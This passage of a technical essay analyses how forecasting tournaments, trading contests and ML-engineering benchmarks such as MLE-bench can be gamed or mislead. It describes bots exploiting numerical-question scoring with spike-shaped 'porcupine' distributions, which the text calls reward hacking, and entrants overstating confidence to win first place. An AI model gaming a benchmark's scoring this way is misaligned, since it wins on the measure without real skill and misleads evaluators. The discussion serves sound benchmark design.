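Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a backtest alone whether any of these flaws changed a published conclusion, and they do not have proof that one did. They found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench, as one would expect, since it uses open questions.

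### Why an honest forecaster should answer 70%

A live forecasting tournament can keep answers from leaking and still give forecasters an incentive to misstate their beliefs. Organisers try to remove that incentive with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p. The expected score is

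q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the first is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, 0.25 by stating 50% or 90%, and 0.30 by stating 100%.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a natural but improper alternative, which is to award forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by stating 70%, but a better score of 0.70 by stating 100%. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the logarithm of that probability, which is proper. The logarithm also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithm by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

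ForecastBench now converts its average Brier scores to an index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. A reader pointed out that the conversion is nonlinear, so the index may not be proper. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed but correctly said that the ranking is unaffected. The conversion preserves the order of the averages. The conversion could change an entrant's best strategy only if the entrant cared about the expected index itself.

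### Why a prize for first place rewards extreme forecasts

Proper scoring rules work when entrants try to maximise their average score. But if only the winner gets a prize, entrants have a reason to maximise their chance of finishing first instead, as Vaughan, Pennock, Krause and colleagues (2021) point out.

Suppose eleven people forecast a single event that they all believe has a 70% chance. If everyone states 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-eleven chance of the prize. If one person states 80% instead, they have a 70% chance of winning outright, because they win if the event happens. Their expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.22, but their chance of winning rises almost eightfold.

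Adding questions doesn't help if they all depend on the same event. Take 100 questions about the policies of the next US government, when each party has an even chance of winning the election. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of being Yes if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes the first party will win and answers 90% throughout. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, an average of 0.41. That average is much worse than 0.25, yet the gambler has about a 50% chance of beating every honest forecaster.

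Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They say it is unclear whether language models do the same. A leaderboard can reward overconfidence even if no model uses this strategy, because a model that happens to be overconfident in the right direction will rank first.

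Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticised Metaculus for giving its prize money to the top few places, which discouraged people from sharing information. Metaculus changed its formula in 2024. It now adds up each entrant's Peer scores, which measure how much better or worse the entrant did than the others on each question. Entrants with a positive total share the prize pool in proportion to the square of that total. In Sylvain's example from *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, three entrants with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool.

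Squaring still rewards some risk. If a total has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of its square is μ² + σ², so for the same mean, an entrant with a more variable total gains. With n independent questions, μ² grows in proportion to n² and σ² only in proportion to n, so skill soon matters far more than risk. This is why Metaculus describes the formula as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions. When one election decides all the questions, σ² also grows in proportion to n², so adding questions no longer makes risk matter less relative to skill.

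If the gambler's rivals all answered 50% and the first party won, only the gambler would have a positive total, and the gambler would take the whole pool. If the other party won, the gambler would get nothing, whereas a Numerai entrant would lose part of their stake. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving related questions less weight and covering many subjects. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single lucky guess cannot decide the result.

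### Copying the market price

The outcome of an open question does not exist yet, but other people's forecasts do, and they are often good. On its tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which had the best score on market questions in 2025, mostly repeated this price. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

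*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates that an entrant would score about 70.9 on the index by copying the price it was shown. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the price when tested individually, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of entries tested. Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results. But other people had singled out these two before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

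ForecastBench's scoring corrects for entrants copying the market price. On each market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the entrant's, so matching the price at the deadline earns zero. The sign of the result then shows whether the entrant improved on the market price. Dominus recommends marking the score of an entrant that only copies the price on the public leaderboard, which would take almost no effort and make the results much easier to interpret.

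Unresolved questions are more vulnerable to gaming. ForecastBench scored market questions against the crowd's forecast until the outcome was known, according to a 2025 presentation. An entrant could look up that forecast and get a nearly perfect provisional score. Because entrants could already see the provisional label, the main advantage of a live tournament is missing until the question resolves.

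Metaculus hides some forecasts that would be worth copying, including the Pros' answers, which bots can't see, and its own community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. But its 2024 rules allowed bots to use public forecasts from other sites, as human forecasters do. This seems reasonable if the aim is to find the most accurate system, but a good score may partly reflect someone else's judgement.

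### Many bots, easy questions and strange distributions

An entrant can make the election gamble safe by entering two bots, one that assumes the first party will win and one that assumes the opposite, because one of them is almost certain to do very well. Even two identical bots would collect two shares of the prize money. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* therefore limits each user to one prize-eligible bot and requires bot makers to let Metaculus staff inspect their code. As with limits on submissions, one person could get around the one-bot limit with several accounts. Metaculus' 2024 rules also barred developers from previewing a bot's answers to open questions and then changing the bot, because that would let a person choose the forecast.

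An entrant might answer only the easy questions. Peer scoring makes this less useful, because everyone does well on easy questions and so nobody gains much from them. Ranking by total instead of average score also helps, because a skipped question earns zero. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, a bot that answered only 51 questions finished 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and enters a probability of 50% for any left unanswered.

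A subtler way to game a forecasting benchmark is to exploit when questions resolve. A question about whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time, but No only at the end. If the organiser averaged scores only up to the date of resolution, an entrant could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus instead averages over the full planned period and counts the days after an early resolution as zero. A leaderboard that adds questions as they resolve would have a mild form of the selection problem that Paleka and colleagues found in backtests.

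Some bot makers have also exploited the scoring of numerical questions. Metaculus originally set up a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month as if the answer could be any decimal. Bots could score much higher by putting all their probability in narrow spikes at whole numbers, which people entering forecasts by hand could not easily do. Metaculus calls this shape a "porcupine distribution" and converts such questions to a whole-number format when it notices them. This is reward hacking even though the answers could not leak, because knowing that aircraft come in whole numbers is not forecasting skill.

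### Changing the outcome or disputing it

Forecasting an event is easier for an entrant who can influence it. Manifold, which supplies some of ForecastBench's questions, has many about personal matters, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. The best protection is to ask about outcomes that no entrant can affect, such as official national statistics. Small prizes also limit the incentive to interfere. The $50,000 prize pool in spring 2026 came to about $170 per scored question, which would rarely cover the cost of changing anything important. An AI company could have a stronger incentive if a leaderboard position were worth far more to it than the prize.

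Somebody also has to decide what happened. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions it asked the bots that spring. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial decisions. They also cite error rates of 1% to 5% when a language model with web search decides the answers.

Such errors weaken even a proper scoring rule. If the organiser records the wrong outcome 2% of the time, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected score by stating 98%. Clear criteria and a named data source, such as a government statistics office, reduce disputes. Annulling a question removes a bad label but also gives the organiser some influence over the result, so the decision should not depend on who would benefit.

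These requirements also narrow the subject matter. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts because a program can easily write and resolve such questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live benchmarks for including questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings, which have little to do with the decisions most users of forecasts face.

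### Slow results that nobody can repeat

Systems join ForecastBench's main leaderboard after a 50-day wait. Preliminary rankings come out after about ten days, but they cover only the dataset questions. CASP takes place every two years, and a FutureEval season lasts about four months. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a two-week contest with about 60 questions and a $1,000 prize, for developers who want faster feedback. Metaculus expects the MiniBench results to be slightly noisier because a program writes and resolves all the questions.

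Getting a precise result takes even longer. In spring 2026, scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. To measure the gap between bots and Pros to within one point either way, Metaculus would need about 1,270 shared questions. At 99 per season, that would take more than four years, and developers would have replaced every model in the contest by then. Telling skill from luck in financial markets can take longer still.

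A question also can't be reused as a live test once its outcome is public, because giving it to a new model would be another backtest. Comparing models over time is therefore as hard with live tournaments as with rolling questions.

FutureEval compares bots with a group of people who answer the same questions each season. ForecastBench has to adjust its scores to make the comparison, because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. It adjusts for each question's estimated difficulty, using models that answered overlapping sets to link the dataset questions. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. The method is a clear improvement, but it gets less reliable as the human forecasts age.

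The published index can also change when nobody has made a new forecast. For market questions, it is

100 × (1 − √(d + C)),

where d is the entrant's average error after subtracting the market's, and C is the market's average error over the whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' d has stayed at −0.0173. Between April and August 2026, harder questions raised C by 37%, and their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Someone who compared Cassi's August figure of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April figure would conclude that people were well ahead, although Cassi led by a point when both figures came from August.

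Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark's human comparison is extrapolated rather than direct. The company has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the results of another single round would also go out of date. Including human forecasters in every round, as Metaculus does, would solve this, but it would require paying skilled forecasters for as long as the benchmark runs.

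## Does changing data punish overfitting, or only add noise?

A live tournament tests models on future data, which may not follow the same patterns as past data. In non-stationary data such as stock returns, a pattern that has held for ten years can fade within months. A model tuned to chance patterns in old data will fail when the data change, but a sound model can fail too. The score alone doesn't show whether a failure came from overfitting.

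### Why scores fall after a backtest

Suppose a model scores S_past in a backtest and S_live over the following months. Let P_past and P_live be its true performance in the two periods, meaning the average it would reach with unlimited data from each. Then

S_past − S_live = (S_past − P_past) + (P_past − P_live) + (P_live − S_live).

- S_past − P_past is the amount by which the backtest flattered the model, through overfitting or luck.
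- P_past − P_live is drift, the effect of changes in the world.
- P_live − S_live is luck in the live period.

Recht and colleagues split the fall in ImageNet scores in much the same way.

Two models can both score 0.03 in a backtest and 0.01 on live data for different reasons. One fitted accidents of the past and would never have scored above 0.01 on new data. The other found a real pattern that other investors then found too. Numerai notes that trading on a pattern removes the mispricing that made it profitable, so a signal loses value as more funds use it.

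New data from an unchanged source would have exposed the overfitted model without penalising the sound one, as the new GSM1k problems did for language models. Data from a later period can also reveal that a model has overfitted to a whole period. A model that learned in the 2010s to favour technology companies would do well on other technology companies from that decade, even if their rise was an accident of the time, so only data from different years could reveal the mistake.

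Even then, the punishment is unreliable. A worthless rule scores about zero on average, so it has roughly an even chance of a positive score in the next round.

### Backtests of 888 trading algorithms

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm and backtest it on historical prices. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their results on at least six months of later data.

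They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

Part of this weakness comes from noise. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 1.4 for half a year. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even those true ratios would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results. But 2.5% is far below a third, so noise in the later results probably isn't the whole explanation.

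Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests an algorithm's author had run, the further the algorithm's later performance fell short of its backtest. This is better evidence of overfitting, because luck in the later period and a general change in the market shouldn't depend on how many backtests the author ran. The link could still have another cause, since authors who ran many backtests may have written different kinds of algorithm.

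A backtest's volatility and hedging predicted later performance better than its Sharpe ratio did. A machine learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it had not seen.

Professional strategies show a similar pattern. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of about 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Complex strategies have more settings to tune, so their larger fall also suggests overfitting, although they might also be more sensitive to real changes in the market.

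### Correcting for the number of strategies tried

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of attempts can produce an impressive backtest, and notes that analysts rarely report how many they made. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for analysts who record that number.

The correction starts from the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

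SR₀ = σ · [(1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is then the level of confidence that the chosen strategy's true ratio exceeds SR₀. It uses a formula that López de Prado (2017) gives for any threshold:

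Z[(SR − SR₀) · √(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 · SR²)],

where SR is the measured ratio per period and n is the number of returns. The terms γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. They lower the confidence in strategies that make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal, because such a strategy can have a high Sharpe ratio until the loss arrives.

Suppose an analyst tests one or more strategies and reports a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.0 from two years of normally distributed daily returns. If every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the measured ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The table shows how much the number of attempts matters.

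| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio without skill | Deflated Sharpe ratio of the reported strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 89% |
| 100 | 1.79 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 34% |

A backtest that would be strong evidence of skill as an analyst's only attempt is little or no evidence if the analyst picked it as the best of a thousand.

The correction depends on an honest count of attempts, which is hard to make even in good faith. Similar strategies don't count as independent attempts, and an analyst who starts from a published idea may not know how many others were tried before it. The deflated ratio also doesn't account for drift, so it can support the claim that a pattern was real in the past, but not that it will last.

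### A year of live forecasts in M6

The M6 competition, the sixth in a series of forecasting contests organised by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, did not use backtests. Teams made predictions about 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like stocks) in 12 consecutive four-week rounds from March 2022 to February 2023. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 forecasting competition* (2022) said that several rounds would let the organisers separate skill from luck.

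*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes two challenges. In the forecasting challenge, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. In the investment challenge, teams chose a portfolio, which could include short positions (bets that a price will fall), and the organisers divided its return by its volatility, much as in a Sharpe ratio. The organisers compared entries with a forecast that gave every fifth a 20% chance and a portfolio that held all 100 assets equally.

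Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 beat these simple references on forecasts, 47 on portfolios, and only 11 on both.

Results were far more consistent in the forecasting challenge than in the investment challenge. Three teams beat the reference forecast in all 12 rounds. If every round had been a coin toss, the expected number of such teams would have been 0.04, so luck is a very poor explanation. No team beat the reference portfolio in all 12 rounds, but one beat it in 11. If the teams' results were independent, coin tosses would produce a team at least that good in more than a third of contests this size.

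A likely reason for the consistent forecasts is that volatility changes more slowly than the direction of prices. A volatile stock often finishes near the top or bottom of the 100, and a steady fund more often finishes near the middle. A team can use this pattern without knowing which way any price will move. However, the 11 teams that beat both references improved on the reference forecast by only 2.2% at most.

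Past investment results were no guide to future ones. Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, simulated an investor who spread money each month across the ten teams with the highest returns in the previous month. The investor's $100 shrank to $87.46, whereas following the ten worst teams turned $100 into $106.95. The market often reversed direction during the contest, so a team that had bet on a rise could lead one month and trail the next, regardless of skill.

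Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, found that the teams' risk-adjusted returns did not differ by more than luck would explain (p = 0.926). Schneider and colleagues used a different joint test and rejected the hypothesis that every team's return beyond its market exposure was zero. But in Staněk's simulations of 163 teams with no skill, an uncorrected joint test rejected equal performance every time, which is a reason to be cautious about such tests with so many teams. Most of Schneider and colleagues' individually significant results were also negative.

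The p-value doesn't rule out that some teams had skill, because a year was too short for the ranking to reliably identify even a very good investor. In Staněk's simulations, a team that could earn almost twice the market's risk-adjusted return had only a 15% chance of finishing in the top ten. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a much longer period to separate skill from luck.

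With so much noise, teams can also benefit from aiming for a high rank instead of a good average return. Staněk designed a strategy that began with mostly short positions, because the other teams mostly bet on rising prices. It copied their positions when it was ahead and moved further away from them when it was far behind. In simulations, it lost money on average but had a 1.9% chance of winning, compared with 0.6% for a typical team. In the real contest, teams that relied less than the median on bets that prices would rise took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year, but they were also overrepresented at the bottom. This fits the strategy but doesn't prove that teams intended it, since any unusual portfolio is likely to finish near the top or bottom.

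### A losing year for Numerai's own models

Numerai's contest has run much longer than M6, and the company enters its own models. It publishes these as Benchmark Models and advises entrants to study why they work. Numerai's *BENCHMARK_MODELS* listed 26 in July 2026. Nine showed a one-year return, all negative, ranging from −2.3% to −16.2%.

Numerai doesn't define this return on the page, but it appears next to each model's stake and most likely measures the gain or loss on that stake. It is not the return on a stock portfolio or on Numerai's hedge fund. A loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model's predictions were worse than chance, because payouts depend partly on what the model adds to the combined forecast. A published model that many entrants imitate may add little.

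The losses still show how much live results can differ from results on past data. Numerai tells entrants to compare their cross-validation results (from repeated tests on held-back parts of the past data) with those of the Benchmark Models. An entrant whose results matched those of the Benchmark Models that lost would have had no warning of a bad year. Numerai also says good validation results mean little because they cover only one period of history.

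The nine failures shouldn't be counted as separate, because the models learned from closely related data and competed in the same market. Numerai also describes its Benchmark Models as gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. One bad year for a shared pattern could have hurt them all. We also can't tell from the returns whether that pattern was an accident of the old data, had stopped working or was merely unlucky. Numerai says that an individual model's results should look close to a random walk, and that the value comes from averaging many different models.

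### How many rounds would it take?

An illustrative calculation shows why live results are so slow to settle. Suppose one model is truly better than another by d = 0.005 in score, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of σ = 0.02 from one independent round to the next. After n rounds, the average difference has a standard error of σ/√n. For the true difference to equal two standard errors,

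n = (2σ/d)² = (2 × 0.02 / 0.005)² = 64.

If each round covers 20 trading days and no two rounds overlap, 64 rounds take about five years. With the 60-day returns Numerai now uses, they would take about 15 years. Even after 64 rounds, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 130 rounds.

Comparing models on the same rounds can help. If each model's score varies by 0.02 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also varies by 0.02, as in the example. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference varies by only 0.009, and 13 rounds are enough. A live contest can therefore compare two similar models in far fewer rounds than two very different ones, if the true difference in score is the same.

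Starting a new round every day helps much less than it appears to. Two 20-day rounds that start on consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days of returns. If daily returns are independent and a model's predictions change slowly, scores from rounds k days apart have a correlation of about 1 − k/20. Adding up these correlations gives

1 + 2 · [(1 − 1/20) + (1 − 2/20) + … + (1 − 19/20)] = 20,

so the average of many daily rounds is as noisy as the average of one-twentieth as many independent ones. Five years of daily rounds supply about 1,260 scores but only about 63 independent rounds' worth of information. A developer who treats all 1,260 as independent will calculate a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 4.5.

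Numerai also tells its entrants that consecutive rounds are essentially the same bet repeated. It reports that experienced participants wait at least three or four months before judging a model. That may be long enough to notice a badly broken model, but four months contain only about four independent 20-day windows.

### Trading contests between language models

Several organisations have used live trading to compare language models. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* presents live markets as an alternative to static benchmarks. In Nof1's first Alpha Arena contest, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025.

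According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek came second with $10,489. The other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. DeepSeek had led at one point with more than $13,000.

The contest lasted 16 days, less than a single 20-day round. Over that period, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of almost 5, so a trader would need a measured ratio of nearly 10 to be two standard errors above zero. Investors hope for a ratio close to 2, according to Schneider and colleagues. Even Fairfield Sentry, a fund that fed money into Bernard Madoff's fraud, reported only 2.47. In *Zero alpha*, Ross simulated random trading and got results much like the models'.

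Nof1 later ran four two-week contests on US technology stocks with eight models. A Bloomberg story in ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. The best result came from Grok 4.20, not Qwen. Qwen made the most profit in a live currency contest described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, but this is weak evidence of skill, because among six equally good models, the winner of one contest would have a one-in-six chance of winning the next.

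These contests show more about how models trade than about which model is best. Under the same prompt, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Frequent trading has predictable costs, but a model's profit or loss may depend on a few market movements.

Some results from longer contests are also hard to interpret. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that language-model agents can trade profitably in real time. One of its agents, using GPT-4.1, earned 40.83% on Tesla shares with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. On another stock, the same agent earned 3.79% with GPT-4.1 but lost 6.89% with Claude Sonnet 4. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models on US stocks and prediction markets in a 50-day test. Over 50 trading days, the luckiest of 21 equally good, independent traders would have a Sharpe ratio about 4 above the average.

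A live contest usually runs each model only once, so it can't show how much randomness in the model's answers affects the result. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this effect by replaying the same market repeatedly in a backtest. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. With that much variation, six equally good models that each ran once would finish with a gap of about 12 points between first and last place. The best and worst models in Wang's 2026 test were only 8.7 points apart.

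Wang ran six models 91 times in total, across a rising market, a falling one and a crash. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. That exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. An agent that held more stocks in a rising market could therefore look more skilful than one that held more cash.

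A repeatable backtest brings back the risk of leaks. In one of Wang's examples, a simple trading rule based on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but many of those headlines came out after the market closed. When the backtest delayed trades until the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

Another way to reduce noise is to give several models the same decisions to make. T.J. (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, replayed 416 situations from a live trading service to a group of leading models. The quality of their decisions was statistically indistinguishable, although some model families chose much more consistently than others. Together with Wang's results, this gives little reason to treat rankings from short trading contests as measures of trading skill.

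### When drift helps

Drift is useful if a benchmark is meant to measure whether a system can keep predicting as conditions change. A fixed dataset can't fully test whether a model detects that an old pattern has stopped working. If the organiser only wants to detect overfitting, new questions from a stable source do so faster and with less noise.

Results also have to arrive quickly. A benchmark that tests forecasts of the next day's electricity demand would collect 64 rounds in just over two months. In practice it would need somewhat longer, because errors on consecutive days of a heatwave are not independent, but still far less than the 15 years required for 60-day stock returns in the earlier example.

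Results are easier to interpret if the organiser runs two reference models in every round, one frozen at the start and one regularly retrained on new data. If the frozen model's score falls and the retrained model's does not, the data have changed in a way that a model could learn. If both scores hold steady while an entrant's score drops sharply and stays low, overfitting is a more likely explanation. The organiser should publish the reference models' prediction scores, not just their returns on a stake, because returns also depend on payout rules and other entrants.

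Contests on stock returns rarely produce enough independent results in a year to rank similar entrants. They are better at revealing overfitting across a large group. The Quantopian study did this by comparing authors who had run many backtests with those who had run few.

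## How closely does each kind of benchmark resemble real machine learning work?

A contest on stock returns may need years to separate two similar models, but it could still be worth running if it tests skills that faster benchmarks leave out. Someone who builds a machine learning system usually has to:

- choose a problem and decide how to measure success
- obtain data and clean them
- design a validation procedure that predicts performance on new data
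- run experiments that take hours or days of computing
- judge whether a small improvement is real or lucky
- keep the finished system working as the data and software change

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI research with ordinary programming, where automatic tests can check whether code is correct. A machine learning program can run without errors and still predict badly, and training the same model twice may give different results.

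The table compares five kinds of benchmark on these tasks. The entries are judgements based on how each kind usually works, and individual benchmarks differ. "Live tournament" means a contest like Numerai's, because entrants to a forecasting tournament such as Metaculus's don't have to train a model.

| Part of the work | Unit-test coding tasks | Puzzles | Past Kaggle contests | Research-engineering tasks | Live tournaments |
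|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | No | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Obtaining and cleaning data | Rarely | No | Partly | Sometimes | Partly |
| Designing validation | Rarely | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Running costly experiments | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging noisy results | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a system working | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Puzzles such as ARC-AGI are the furthest from real machine learning work, since each comes with a few exact examples and no data to collect or clean. Unit-test tasks are closer, because machine learning engineers write a lot of ordinary software.

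Code that passes fair tests may still not be usable. In a 2025 review, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of the code they checked ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests and poor code quality. Newer models are much stronger, so more of the code that passes tests may now be usable, but unit-test pass rates can't measure that.

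### Seventy-five past Kaggle contests

MLE-bench is the best-known benchmark of machine learning engineering. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 completed Kaggle contests. They excluded the less carefully vetted "Community" contests, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75, which cover images, text, signals and other kinds of data. Contestants predicted how quickly the mRNA in a COVID-19 vaccine would degrade in one contest, and looked for traces of ink in ancient scrolls in another.

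The agent gets the contest description and the data, and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It can check whether the file's format is valid, but it doesn't get a score. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so for many contests Chan and colleagues made a new test set, usually from a tenth of the public training data. They compare the agent's result with the contest's private leaderboard and award a medal by Kaggle's rules. In contests with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

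The best agent in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview with a program called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. By November 2026, Pro² Agent had reached 70.7% in 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result, and 76.0% in 48 hours. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals on 54 of the 75 tasks, or 72%, but it counts a task if any of three runs won a medal, which is more generous than the usual medal rate. In 2024, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when only the best of eight attempts at each contest counted.

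Many developers use a cheaper version with only the 22 simplest contests, described in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository. An entry posted by warlockee (2026), in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, has a medal rate equivalent to winning medals in 20 of the 22.

These medals aren't quite equivalent to a human contestant's, because the agents can use methods invented after the contest closed and their hardware varies greatly. Chan and colleagues gave each agent one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used eight, each with 141 gigabytes.

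MLE-bench is also static. Its contests have been public for years, and winners often explain their solutions online. The rules forbid agents from looking up those solutions or writing predictions from memory. A program compares each submission with 50 public solutions and flags close copies, but it can't detect an agent that remembers only the winning strategy.

Chan and colleagues tested for memorisation by rewriting all the contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2.3 points, so memory could still account for up to a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The result is also weak evidence about agents that now win medals in most of the contests.

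Developers run MLE-bench's grader on their own computers, so they are responsible for keeping the test scores from the agent. The Orze entry includes a declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set. This is weaker protection than Kaggle's, where contestants never have the private answers.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have clear problem statements, clean data and fixed metrics. Researchers often have to work out all three for themselves.

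### Choosing which model to submit

MLE-bench tests whether an agent can tell which of its own models is best. An agent may write dozens of programs in 24 hours but has to submit one set of predictions, which it chooses using a validation score that may be wrong.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repeatedly draft, test and revise programs. The agents chose their final program by its validation score. According to the team's later AIRA2 paper, choosing by test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

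An agent that chooses a program without seeing test scores could not recover all of that loss, because choosing the highest test score also selects for luck on the test set. The comparison therefore makes validation look somewhat worse than it is.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then investigated why the validation scores had misled the agents. The earlier agents had split the data themselves, often differently for each program, and reported their own scores. In the new version, the researchers fixed the splits in advance. Agents trained models on 80% of the labelled data, and a separate program scored the models on another 10% without showing the agents the answers. The final choice depended on the last 10%, which the search had not used.

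On 30 of the MLE-bench contests, agents that scored themselves reached an average leaderboard percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. With the fixed splits, they reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

Overfitting to the scoring data was probably not the main cause. If it had been, choosing the final model on the 10% used during the search should have worked much worse than choosing it on the unseen 10%, but the difference was marginal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores were mostly noisy, and that agents had kept programs that had been scored on lucky splits.

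A fixed split makes programs easier to compare because every program is tested on the same easy and hard items. Suppose an agent compares 50 equally good programs, and the choice of split gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. With independent splits, the best score will be about 4.5 points above the average by chance. If all 50 programs use the same split and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, that gap falls to about 1.4 points, so a program that really is 3 points better has a good chance of being chosen.

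The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less noise, because the new procedure also removed bugs in the agents' own scoring code. One bug produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data. The agents' choices still fell about four percentile points short of the best choice by test score.

This makes the task less realistic, however, because designing the validation is one of the harder parts of machine learning, and here the researchers did it for the agent. The higher score is better evidence about the agent's modelling, but it doesn't show that the agent could have designed reliable validation itself.

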